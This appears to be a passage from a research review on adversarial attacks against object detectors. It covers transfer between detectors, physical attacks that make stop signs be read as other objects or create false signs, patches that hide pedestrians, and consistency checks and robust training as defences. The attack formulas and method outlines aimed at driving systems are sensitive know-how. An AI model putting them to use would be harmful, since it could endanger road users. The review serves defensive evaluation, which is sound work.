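| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 17.0 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 2.63 | 17.9 |
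| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |

The backbone affects how well an attack transfers more than the detector's design does. A perturbation computed on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 reduces RetinaNet with the same backbone to 2.2 mAP but leaves Faster R-CNN with Swin-T at 17.0. The surrogate's design still has some effect, because perturbations computed on RetinaNet do more damage than those computed on Faster R-CNN to every detector whose backbone differs from the surrogate's.

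Earlier results from Chow and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their Faster R-CNN and both SSD models had VGG16 backbones, but untargeted TOG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN barely affected the SSD models. SSD300 fell from 76.11 to 75.80 mAP and SSD512 from 79.83 to 78.09. However, perturbations computed on SSD512 lowered Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 35.98. UEA's perturbations did transfer from Faster R-CNN to both SSD models, but their largest pixel changes were about eleven times as big as TOG's.

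Resizing could explain much of the failure on SSD300, because shrinking the images to 300 pixels also weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN. It cannot explain the failure on SSD512, because the same perturbations still reduced Faster R-CNN to 15.07 mAP at 500 pixels. Chen and colleagues used twice the budget and four times as many rounds, which may have helped. Their detectors may also have had more similar features, since networks with the same backbone often start from the same pretrained weights. Comparing two ResNet-50 detectors trained from different starting weights would show whether a shared architecture alone is enough for the attack to transfer.

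An attack that transfers to another detector can cause different errors there. Chen and colleagues counted the objects reported under the attack computed on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. Faster R-CNN reported far more false objects, especially riders and motorcycles, than Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone. The attack still cut Mask R-CNN's mAP from 19.8 to 1.5, but an attacker who wanted a false rider would probably have had less success on that model.

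Patches that hide people also transfer unevenly. In *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), patches computed on YOLO detectors hid people from Faster R-CNN in only 3.81 to 29.90 per cent of cases. The lower figure is no better than the 5 per cent for a plain white patch. However, a separate comparison in the same paper gives 77 to 79 per cent for a patch computed on YOLOv2, so the range is uncertain.

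### Moving the labels with the image

An attacker can improve transfer by randomly altering several copies of the image in each round of the attack, for example by rotating them or shuffling blocks of the image, and averaging their gradients. Averaging tends to cancel out patterns that work only with one exact arrangement of pixels on the surrogate. This works well against image classifiers, where a rotated dog is still labelled "dog".

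Liang and Pun explain why the same methods had done poorly against detectors. If the attacker swaps the left and right halves of a picture, a dog on the left moves to the right, but the loss still expects it on the left. The gradient then describes the wrong part of the image. Their remedy is to apply the same movement to the boxes:

ḡ = (1/N) Σₖ ∇ₓ L( f(Tₖ(x)), Sₖ(y) )

Here f is the surrogate, y is the list of boxes and labels, and Tₖ is the full alteration of copy k. Sₖ is the part of Tₖ that moves things around; it excludes changes such as added noise. If the edge of a shuffled block cuts through a box, Sₖ splits the box.

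They tested four existing attacks on 5,000 COCO images with a budget of 10 and ten rounds, using a small YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 model as the only surrogate. Moving the boxes reduced the average mAP over ten detectors, including the surrogates, from 17.89 to 5.25. The table shows the most effective combination, an attack called SIA computed on YOLOv5.

| Detector | Clean | Boxes left in place | Boxes moved with the image |
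|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (surrogate) | 38.85 | 1.57 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv12 | 50.85 | 16.11 | 3.10 |
| Faster R-CNN | 33.70 | 10.73 | 1.31 |
| RT-DETR | 51.90 | 19.28 | 5.73 |
| SSD | 24.92 | 17.23 | 10.59 |

These results weaken the case that differences in design protect a detector from transferred errors. Attacks built on one small convolutional surrogate ruined the accuracy of both RT-DETR, which is a transformer, and YOLOv12, which is much newer than YOLOv5. SSD, one of the two oldest designs in the table, kept the most accuracy. All the detection tests used random alterations, so they show the value of moving the boxes but not of the alterations.

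At the same budget and on the same dataset, the context-aware attack produced its chosen label in 17.6 per cent of attempts on unseen detectors. The two methods differ in too many ways for this gap to measure how hard it is to force a chosen label. Better transfer methods might raise the 17.6 per cent rate considerably.

Liang and Pun ran targeted attacks only on segmentation networks, with white-box access. The attacks worked when the labels moved with each altered copy of the image but failed almost completely when the labels stayed in place, so misalignment seems to harm targeted attacks even more than untargeted ones. To test this on detectors, an attacker could replace "dog" with "cat" in the list y, move that entry with each altered copy, and count how often an unseen detector labels the dog as a cat.

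## Tests with physical objects

In nearly all the tests so far, the attacker edited the digital image that the detector receives. An attacker who can only alter an object in front of the camera cannot control individual pixel values. The printer changes the colours, the light varies, and the object's size and shape in the image depend on the camera's position. These changes would probably destroy a perturbation with a budget of 8, so physical attacks use large, plainly visible patterns. Their success is therefore not evidence that faint perturbations work on physical objects.

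Distance alone removes much of a pattern's detail. A sign 320 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 5 feet is 40 pixels wide in one taken from 40 feet. Each pixel in the distant photograph covers the same area as an 8-by-8 block of pixels in the near one, so fine detail averages out and only broad areas of colour remain.

### Optimising over simulated views

To find a pattern that works from many positions, attackers use Expectation over Transformation, a technique first developed for image classifiers. In each round, the attacker pastes the pattern into a photograph at a random position, size and angle, then adjusts it to lower the loss in that view. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted this technique to Faster R-CNN. They minimised

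E [ (1/m) Σᵢ Lᵢ( M(b, p, t), y′ ) ] + c · ‖ p − p₀ ‖²

Here p is the altered sign, p₀ is the ordinary one, and M pastes p into a background b with a random transformation t. Lᵢ is the classification loss for the chosen class y′ in region proposal i, and m is the number of proposals. The expectation E averages over backgrounds and transformations. Gradients cannot pass through NMS, so Chen and colleagues ran the detector first and held the surviving proposals fixed while computing each update.

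The constant c controls how closely the sign must match its normal appearance. A smaller c produces a more conspicuous sign that works under more conditions.

The procedure is similar to training a universal perturbation, except that it averages over views of one object instead of over many unrelated scenes. The pattern may fail under any condition the attacker did not simulate.

### A stop sign reported as a person or a ball

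Chen and colleagues altered only the red part of a stop sign and left the white lettering alone, so people could still read it. They chose "person" and "sports ball" as target labels because these objects are relatively similar to a stop sign in size and shape. They also made an untargeted sign, and produced two versions of each of the three signs, one with a strong pattern and one with a weak pattern.

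Indoors, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A targeted attack counted as successful only if the chosen label had the highest confidence of all labels reported for the sign, and that confidence was at least 30 per cent. They then filmed the signs that had strong patterns from a car approaching at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 200 feet away. The table gives the percentage of photographs or video frames, and "any error" includes frames where the detector found nothing.

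| Sign | Indoors, chosen label | Indoors, any error | From the car, chosen label | From the car, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, strong pattern | 87 | 93 | 47 | 99.8 |
| Sports ball, strong pattern | 40 | 93 | 36 | 100 |
| Untargeted, strong pattern | – | 73 | – | 100 |
| Person, weak pattern | 13 | 13 | – | – |
| Sports ball, weak pattern | 27 | 53 | – | – |
| Untargeted, weak pattern | – | 53 | – | – |

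Indoors, the two strong targeted patterns caused errors equally often but produced the chosen label at very different rates. The detector reported the "sports ball" sign as a cake in eight of the 15 photographs, including all five taken from 10 or 15 feet. From 20 feet or more, it reported a ball every time. A car approaching this sign would therefore pass through a range where its detector still misidentifies the sign, but not as a ball.

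The gap is larger in the video. The detector reported the "person" sign as a person in 190 of 405 frames, as a stop sign in one, and as nothing in the other 214. It recognised a real stop sign beside the altered one in every frame, so distance alone does not explain the missing detections. Most of the drive was beyond 40 feet, the limit of the indoor test. At long range, the pattern probably removed the evidence for a stop sign without leaving enough detail to suggest a person.

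The attack also failed at a wide viewing angle. From 5 feet away at 60 degrees, the detector recognised all six altered signs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, which did not simulate the distortion of a sign seen from the side.

The weak patterns did much worse than the strong ones indoors, but Chen and colleagues printed the two kinds on different machines. Some of the gap may therefore come from the printers.

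The "sports ball" sign is also hard to classify as either mislabelling or fabrication. Chen and colleagues note that the pattern looks like a baseball or tennis ball painted in the upper right corner, and the detector placed its box around that part. The attack thus seems to have added a ball and suppressed detection of the sign. Some universal perturbations similarly contain a faint outline of the object they fabricate. The "person" sign, by contrast, has no recognisable human features.

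Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of the strong "person" sign through seven other detectors. Four detectors still found a stop sign in at least 11 photographs, and the other three did so in four or fewer. These counts do not show whether any of the seven reported a person.

### False stop signs on a wall

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the "creation" attack, which uses physical stickers to make YOLOv2 report a nonexistent object with a label the attacker chose, in this case a stop sign.

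YOLO multiplies a box's objectness by its class probability, and the detector kept any box for which the product was at least 0.1. The attack therefore first raises a box's objectness to 0.2, then raises the probability of "stop sign", which only has to reach 0.5.

Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 falsely detected stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video. They call these results preliminary because they spent much less time on this attack than on their main one, which hides real stop signs. The stickers' success depended on their size, their surroundings and the camera's movement, presumably because the optimisation covered fewer simulated conditions.

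The low threshold also raised the success rate, since a false sign with a confidence of 0.15 counted here but would have failed under the 30 per cent rule in *ShapeShifter*. Having several copies in view probably raised it too, because the detector could report a sign from any one of them.

Eykholt and colleagues did not test the creation attack outdoors, but their results for the hiding attack suggest that its success rate would be lower there. With a poster over a real sign, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 85.6 per cent of indoor frames and 72.5 per cent of outdoor frames. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the poster's pattern, missed it in 85.9 per cent of indoor frames and 40.2 per cent of outdoor frames.

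### Logos that a detector reports as traffic signs

In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) looked for ordinary-looking company logos that a detector mistakes for traffic signs. A sticker that looks like noise may attract more attention. They used an existing generative network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a logo. Their attack leaves the network unchanged and searches for values of z that produce a logo the detector detects as the chosen kind of sign.

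Without a further constraint, the search drifts towards unusual values of z, for which the model draws distorted logos. The loss therefore includes the penalty

D = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in z. The model learned to draw logos from numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, for which the penalty is zero. If the standard deviation doubles, the penalty rises to 0.81. Kotuliak and colleagues support their claim that the resulting logos look natural with example pictures, not with a test on human observers.

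The attacker chooses the label here too, but only from the three broad categories the detectors recognised: prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs. Within 2,000 rounds, the search found a suitable logo in 67 and 76 per cent of runs on two Faster R-CNN models, but in only 5 per cent of runs on an SSD model.

Kotuliak and colleagues printed nine logos, one for each combination of category and detector, and photographed each from six positions. The detectors reported many of them as signs with 99 per cent confidence, though average confidence was lower from the two least favourable positions. None of the detectors reported a sign when shown two ordinary logos, but two is a small control group. Many real logos have the bold shapes and colours of traffic signs, and a larger sample would show how often these detectors mistake ordinary logos for signs.

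In digital images, 51 to 64 per cent of the logos computed on one Faster R-CNN model also fooled the other, and 17 to 28 per cent fooled the SSD model. These rates are high compared with those for chosen labels in Cai and colleagues' tests on unseen detectors, but the tasks are very different because the logos had no perturbation budget and the detectors had only three classes. Kotuliak and colleagues do not say whether the second detector had to report the same category as the first.

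### One pattern with several effects

A printed pattern normally affects every detector that views it, for as long as it stays in place. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a pattern designed to have no effect until the attacker changes the scene, for instance by shining coloured light on the pattern. Under one colour, the detector should report a stop sign as a traffic light, and under another it should miss the sign.

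The loss has a term for each condition, including one that rewards correct detection in normal light. A single pattern has to satisfy all of them, so each added effect makes the search harder. In a digital test, the success rate fell to 4.7 per cent with seven effects and to zero with eight.

Jiang and colleagues ran the physical tests on a closed campus road, using cameras mounted on a small driving robot. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those on digital images.

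| Detector | Digital, "traffic light" | Digital, sign missed | Physical, "traffic light" | Physical, sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 60.2 | 98.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 75.4 | 91.2 | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.1 | 90.6 | 69.2 | 96.1 |

Attempts to make the detector report the chosen label succeeded 16 to 32 percentage points less often on a real road than in digital images, while attempts to hide the sign succeeded slightly more often. (Elsewhere in the paper, the two digital figures for YOLOv3 are swapped. If that version is correct, the drop for the chosen label is even larger.) Jiang and colleagues point out that hiding, unlike relabelling, only requires the detector's confidence to fall.

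The results of the physical tests also depend heavily on the time of day. At around two in the afternoon, YOLOv5 reported a traffic light in 1.2 per cent of cases and missed the sign in 20.3 per cent, because sunlight drowns out the coloured light. At twilight, the rates were 58.8 and 96.7 per cent. These rates match the main results for YOLOv5, which therefore seem to come from the most favourable of the three times tested. At night, the relabelling rate was 50.0 per cent, but the detector recognised the sign in only 7.0 per cent of cases without the coloured light, so the pattern could hardly count as harmless until activated.

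Jiang and colleagues report that all the intended behaviours occurred together in 36.7 to 48.7 per cent of cases. The lowest figure, for Faster R-CNN, is too low to match the separate failure rates, which were 6.3 per cent for normal detection, 30.8 per cent for relabelling and 3.9 per cent for hiding. If these rates came from the same frames, at least 59 per cent of the frames should have shown all three behaviours. The combined measure may use a stricter rule, such as requiring success at every brightness of the light.

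Surprisingly, a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN made YOLOv3 report a traffic light in 88.7 per cent of physical tests, compared with 60.2 per cent for a pattern computed on YOLOv3 itself. In digital images, the same transfer succeeded in only 41.5 per cent of cases. This may be because a brightly coloured light on a sign already looks somewhat like a traffic light. The published results do not include a rate for an ordinary stop sign under the same light, which would show how much of the effect comes from the pattern.

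*SwitchPatch* has no test in which a detector reports an object where there is none. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that a nearby traffic cone activates, but they physically tested only whether it could hide the sign.

### Patterns that hide people and vehicles

Most recent physical attacks aim to make a detector miss something. *PBCAT* (2025) describes how attacks that hide people progressed from printed patches to clothing with patterns that work from several sides or resemble camouflage. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) measures an attack's success by how long the detector fails to detect a person wearing a printed patch as a car approaches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests patches for the same purpose at different angles and distances.

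*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that hide vehicles as well as people. The false detections it mentions occur only in a driving simulator, and the attacker does not choose their label. It shows its physical results in pictures and gives no success rates. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) covers printed untargeted patches and measures how much they reduce the detector's confidence in the real object.

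In daylight, the *SwitchPatch* pattern hid the stop sign about 17 times as often as it produced the chosen label. A high hiding rate can therefore accompany a relabelling rate close to zero, so success at hiding objects is not evidence that an attacker can choose their labels in the physical world.

### Few objects and separate frames

The chosen-label tests show that a pattern can still work after being printed and captured by a camera, which no digital test can establish. However, they cover a much narrower range of cases than digital tests do. Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images for each of eight classes, whereas the physical tests used altered stop signs, stickers that imitate stop signs, and nine logos. The newest detector tested physically was YOLOv5, and none was a transformer.

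The samples are also small. The 87 per cent for the "person" sign is 13 of 15 photographs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 98 per cent, even if the photographs are treated as independent. The video frames add little independent evidence, because the 405 frames of the "person" test, at 24 frames per second, cover about 17 seconds of one drive past one sign.

*APRICOT* (2019) is a more varied collection of photographs of printed patches in public places, with natural differences in distance, lighting and angle. The patches target several object categories on three detectors trained on COCO. *Segment and Complete* (2021) reports that the collection has 1,011 photographs of sixty patches, about 17 per patch. Running newer detectors on these photographs and counting how often they report the targeted category would extend the evidence with little effort.

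The tests also score each image separately, whereas a driving system combines detections over time. Eykholt and colleagues note that a real system would generally act on a majority of predictions rather than a few frames, and they leave open whether their attacks would affect a complete control system.

A majority vote over all the frames of each drive in *ShapeShifter* would yield no object for either sign, because the detector found nothing at the "person" sign in 53 per cent of frames and nothing at the "sports ball" sign in 64 per cent. The attacks would have hidden the stop sign without giving it the chosen label. A vote over only the last second or two could turn out differently, because the ball detections came as the car drew closer. The order of the detections therefore matters as much as their number, but a success rate averaged over all frames does not show it.

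## Tests against consistency checks and robust training

Researchers ran nearly all the tests so far on undefended detectors. A defence can exploit the attacker's choice of label, which may not fit the rest of the scene. A cow in a living room or a sheep in a traffic lane is unlikely enough to suggest an error, even if the detector reports it with high confidence.

### Checking labels against their surroundings

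Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a consistency check for Faster R-CNN. An additional network passes information among all the region proposals and the whole scene. The check then builds a "context profile" for each proposal from the region's own features and numbers that describe how the other regions and the scene changed those features. For a stop sign, the profile might reflect a nearby zebra crossing.

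For each class, Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained each one only on profiles of its own class from clean images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar profiles badly. If an attack makes the detector label a dog as a cat, the check passes the dog's profile to the "cat" autoencoder. The reconstruction error will probably be large, and the check raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Another autoencoder covers the background, so the check can also catch vanishing attacks.

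*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that uses only the detector's list of objects, so it works with any detector. The check divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each detection into a "word" combining a class and a grid cell. It then hides one word at a time, and a language model estimates how likely that word is, given the others. The lowest estimate becomes the score for the whole image. If the list contained a sofa, a television and a cow, the cow would probably have the lowest estimate.

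Lowering a check's alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. To compare checks without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a check rates a random attacked example as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. The table gives the AUC for each type of attack.

| Check and detector | Dataset | Changed label | Vanishing | False object |
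|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Yin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Yin and colleagues, YOLO | PASCAL VOC | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Yin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Yin and colleagues, YOLO | COCO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

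Li and colleagues scored individual regions, whereas Yin and colleagues scored whole images. Scored by image on PASCAL VOC, the earlier check had an AUC of 0.93 for changed labels, 0.95 for vanishing objects and 0.87 for false objects in Yin and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues' fabrication attack gave the false object a chosen label. Yin and colleagues define their attacks more loosely, counting any wrong label or any false object.

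The language-model check supports the idea that false labels expose an attack. On COCO, it detects changed labels and false objects fairly well but does little better than guessing when an object vanishes. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, and the list of detected objects usually remains plausible without one of them.

The check for Faster R-CNN, by contrast, detects vanishing attacks best. When the detector calls a dog "background", the region still has the features of a dog, so the mismatch is easy to detect without the rest of the scene. When Li and colleagues ran their check on the region's own features alone, its AUC on COCO was 0.90 for changed labels and 0.81 for false objects, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for the full check. Much of the full check's performance therefore seems to come from comparing the label with the object's appearance, although a region's features also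 contain some information about its surroundings.

This could make the check weaker against TFA, because features copied from a real cat would fit the label "cat" better than the features left by an output attack. Li and colleagues used a standard output attack, so their results don't show whether this happens. They also found that false objects were harder to detect when they overlapped little with a real object, as is usual for a fabricated cat on bare pavement.

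### False alarms

In a separate test, Li and colleagues perturbed 1,000 stop signs from COCO so that Faster R-CNN misclassified all of them. The check detected 54 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 74 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent and 93 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. An older method, which compares the output on the original image with the output on a smoothed version with fewer colours, detected none at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and only 8 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent.

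These false-alarm rates are per region, and one photograph contains many regions. If clean photographs each had 50 regions with independent errors, a rate of 0.1 per cent per region would cause an alarm in about 5 per cent of them, and a rate of 1 per cent would cause one in about 40 per cent. Errors in overlapping regions are probably not independent, so the true figures should be lower, but a system that checks every video frame would still have to handle many false alarms.

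### Labels that fit the scene

No context check can flag a wrong label that fits the scene. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs misses a bus relabelled as a car. They argue that such errors do less harm, since a self-driving vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car is still unlikely to hit it. This is reasonable for mislabelling but not for fabrication, because a pedestrian is plausible in almost any street and a false one in front of a vehicle could make it brake. Similar classes are also the easiest to swap, so the relabellings that succeed most often may be the hardest to catch from the list of detected objects alone.

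The language model has nothing to compare in an image with only one object, and Yin and colleagues excluded such images. Their results therefore don't apply to, say, a lone stop sign on a country road.

Neither group adapted its attacks to the defence. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) did so for the Faster R-CNN check in *ADC*. At a threshold that flagged a tenth of clean images, the check's detection rate fell from 88 to 16 per cent for successful mislabelling attacks on COCO and from 81 to 14 per cent for successful chosen-label fabrications. The high AUC values therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the check or ignore it.

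In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who has only one attempt and gets no feedback from the defended system. The attacker chooses labels for several objects together so that the full list of labels stays plausible. For example, to have a crosswalk labelled as a boat, the attacker might also have a nearby stop sign labelled as water. An attempt succeeds only if the detector gives the main object its chosen label and the consistency check accepts the full list.

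Cai and colleagues computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN and tested them on that detector and on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "unseen" columns show the average for the last three detectors.

| Labels and budget | PASCAL VOC, surrogate | PASCAL VOC, unseen | COCO, surrogate | COCO, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for the other objects, budget 10 | 30.4 | 15.7 | 39.6 | 14.1 |
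| Only the main object changed, budget 10 | 48.2 | 16.3 | 47.2 | 13.7 |
| Planned labels, budget 10 | 70.6 | 26.3 | 58.2 | 19.4 |
| Random labels for the other objects, budget 30 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 55.4 | 25.6 |
| Only the main object changed, budget 30 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 68.4 | 24.7 |
| Planned labels, budget 30 | 93.0 | 53.5 | 82.8 | 36.1 |

Planning adds about 6 to 18 percentage points on unseen detectors compared with changing only the main object. Cai and colleagues emphasise the comparison with random labels, which makes planning look better than it is because each random label is another chance to break the context. On the surrogate, random labels do worse than leaving the other objects alone.

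It is unclear how much of this gain comes from passing the check, because Cai and colleagues do not report its two conditions separately. Changing the other objects may also make the main object easier to relabel, as their earlier context-aware attack suggested.

The defence in this test was also much simpler than those of Li and Yin. It accepted a list of labels if every pair had occurred together in the training photographs, and it ignored positions, sizes and appearance. At a budget of 30, it must have accepted at least 68.4 per cent of the COCO attacks that changed only one object, since that many succeeded on the surrogate. The attacker and defender also used the same record of which labels occur together, which Cai and colleagues note is rarely realistic. Their results show that planning defeats a basic plausibility rule, but not that it would defeat a check that also uses the region's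 features.

Saving the images as JPEGs at a quality setting of 95, which removes little visible detail, also reduced the planned attack's average success on unseen detectors. On PASCAL VOC, the average fell from 26.3 to 17.4 per cent at a budget of 10, but only from 53.5 to 49.2 per cent at a budget of 30.

### Comparing a detector with a segmentation model

Instead of judging whether a scene is plausible, a defence can run a second model on the same image and see whether the two agree. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and colleagues paired object detectors with instance segmentation models, which outline each object and label it. A detection counts as consistent if both models give the object the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently, for example with an IoU above 0.5. The score for the image is

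C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

where M is the number of consistent detections and N_det and N_seg are the numbers of objects that the two models report. (Chen and colleagues write this as the harmonic mean of M/N_det and M/N_seg, which gives the same result.) The system flags the image if C falls below a threshold.

They tested all 30 pairings of six detectors with five segmentation models on 1,000 driving scenes, using the same untargeted perturbations as in their transfer experiments. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and most had one above 0.95, whether the attack was against the detector or the segmentation model.

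In Chen and colleagues' results, the check worked best when both models had similar architectures. The best pairs, with an AUC of 0.999, combined similar R-CNN designs with ResNet backbones. The perturbations transferred between these models but caused different errors in each, so the outputs no longer matched. The same pairs also agreed particularly well on clean images, which made the drop in agreement easier to detect. One would expect the opposite result, since a perturbation that fools one model is more likely to fool another with the same architecture. Chen and colleagues also suggest early in the paper that different backbones may be safer.

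The lower scores of some mixed pairs may have little to do with transfer. Even on clean images, one of the segmentation models, Mask2Former, detected many objects that were not there. Its output would often differ from that of a paired detector before any attack.

The advantage of a shared architecture also depends on the errors being arbitrary. If an attacker fabricates a rider at a fixed place and both models report it there, the false rider counts as a consistent detection. Models with similar features seem more likely to make the same error, so a shared backbone could be a weakness against chosen-label attacks. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

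The score also changes little in response to a single false label. Suppose each model reports ten objects in a clean image and nine of them match, so C is 0.90. Adding 40 false boxes to the detector's output lowers C to 18/60, or 0.30, but adding one false rider lowers it only to 18/21, or 0.86. Relabelling one of the matched objects lowers it to 0.80. A threshold high enough to catch these small changes would probably flag many clean images, since Chen and colleagues warn of false alarms even at 0.75. The AUC of 0.999 is therefore evidence that the method catches attacks that ruin the whole output, but not that it catches attacks that change one label.

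Chen and colleagues adapted an attack to their defence by trying to fool both models while keeping the models' outputs similar. This raised the average consistency score to 0.52, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary attack on the detector and 0.91 for clean images, but the AUC remained at 0.95. The adapted attack still reduced the models to 1.2 and 2.7 mAP, so it was not an attempt to change one label and leave everything else intact. Chen and colleagues also say the attack's loss could be improved, and a better version might be harder to catch.

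They do not name the pair of models in this experiment, but its clean scores match those of RetinaNet with a PVT backbone and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50. If that is the pair, they did not test the adapted attack on the kind of pair they recommend. Two models with the same backbone might be easier to fool consistently, because the attacker would have to change similar features in both.

They also drove a test vehicle towards a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern. The sign fooled the detector at distances of 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still recognised it, and the system detected the attack. The pattern was meant to disrupt the detector, not to produce a chosen label.

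### Training on attacked images

Consistency checks raise an alarm but leave the detector as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training tries to make the detector itself more robust by including attacked images in its training. In the standard form, it looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ:  E [ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In adversarial training, an attack first searches for the perturbation of each training image that most increases the loss, measured against the correct boxes and labels. The training step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. A ten-round attack adds about ten forward and backward passes to each training step, so training takes far longer.

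Robust training also makes the detector less accurate on clean images. One likely reason is that the detector has to rely less on fine details that help identify objects but that a small perturbation can change. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* reported an early example in 2019. Its robust SSD detector scored 27.8 mAP on clean COCO images, compared with 39.8 for the standard version. Under a 20-round attack with a perturbation budget of 8, the robust detector scored 16.5 mAP, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

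*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) recommends starting a detector's training from a backbone that has already been adversarially trained. Compared with an ordinary backbone, this raised the average precision of FCOS, a single-pass detector, by 7.5 points at an IoU of 0.5 under one attack on COCO with a budget of 4.

More recent results still show a large loss of clean accuracy. In 2026, Chen and colleagues applied RobustDet, a 2022 method, to a Faster R-CNN for driving scenes. RobustDet first estimates whether an image has been attacked and then adjusts the network's convolution filters accordingly, so clean and attacked images don't have to share one fixed set of weights. The table shows the detector's mAP under 40 rounds of attack with a budget of 16.

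| Detector | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Faster R-CNN | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| Faster R-CNN with RobustDet | 19.8 | 6.2 |

The defended detector loses about a third of its clean accuracy and still performs poorly under attack. By a rough calculation, its average mAP would exceed the standard detector's only if attackers had altered more than about 63 per cent of the images. For the SSD detector from 2019, the figure is 47 per cent. This average understates the value of robustness if errors under attack are especially dangerous, but it shows how much accuracy a system would lose in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues say that better training settings might improve their RobustDet result, so it does not set a limit on what the method can achieve.

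They also compare the two defences directly, giving a "detection rate" of 99.9 per cent for their consistency check and 19 per cent for RobustDet. But the first figure is the share of attacked images that the check flagged, while the second is the share for which RobustDet's output still agreed sufficiently with the real objects. Flagging an image does not give the system a correct list of the objects in it.

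Chen and colleagues attacked the RobustDet model directly, which is a fairer test than reusing perturbations computed on the undefended model. It is unclear whether they also tried to mislead the part of the model that estimates whether an image has been attacked. An attack that made that part classify the image as clean might do more damage.

None of these results for robust training includes a success rate for chosen labels. Robust training should make such attacks harder, because it reduces the effect of small pixel changes. However, the perturbations used in training are designed to maximize the total loss, and a single false cat raises it very little, so the detector may see few such examples during training. Running TFA on standard and robust versions of the same detector and counting the false cats would show how much protection the training gives.
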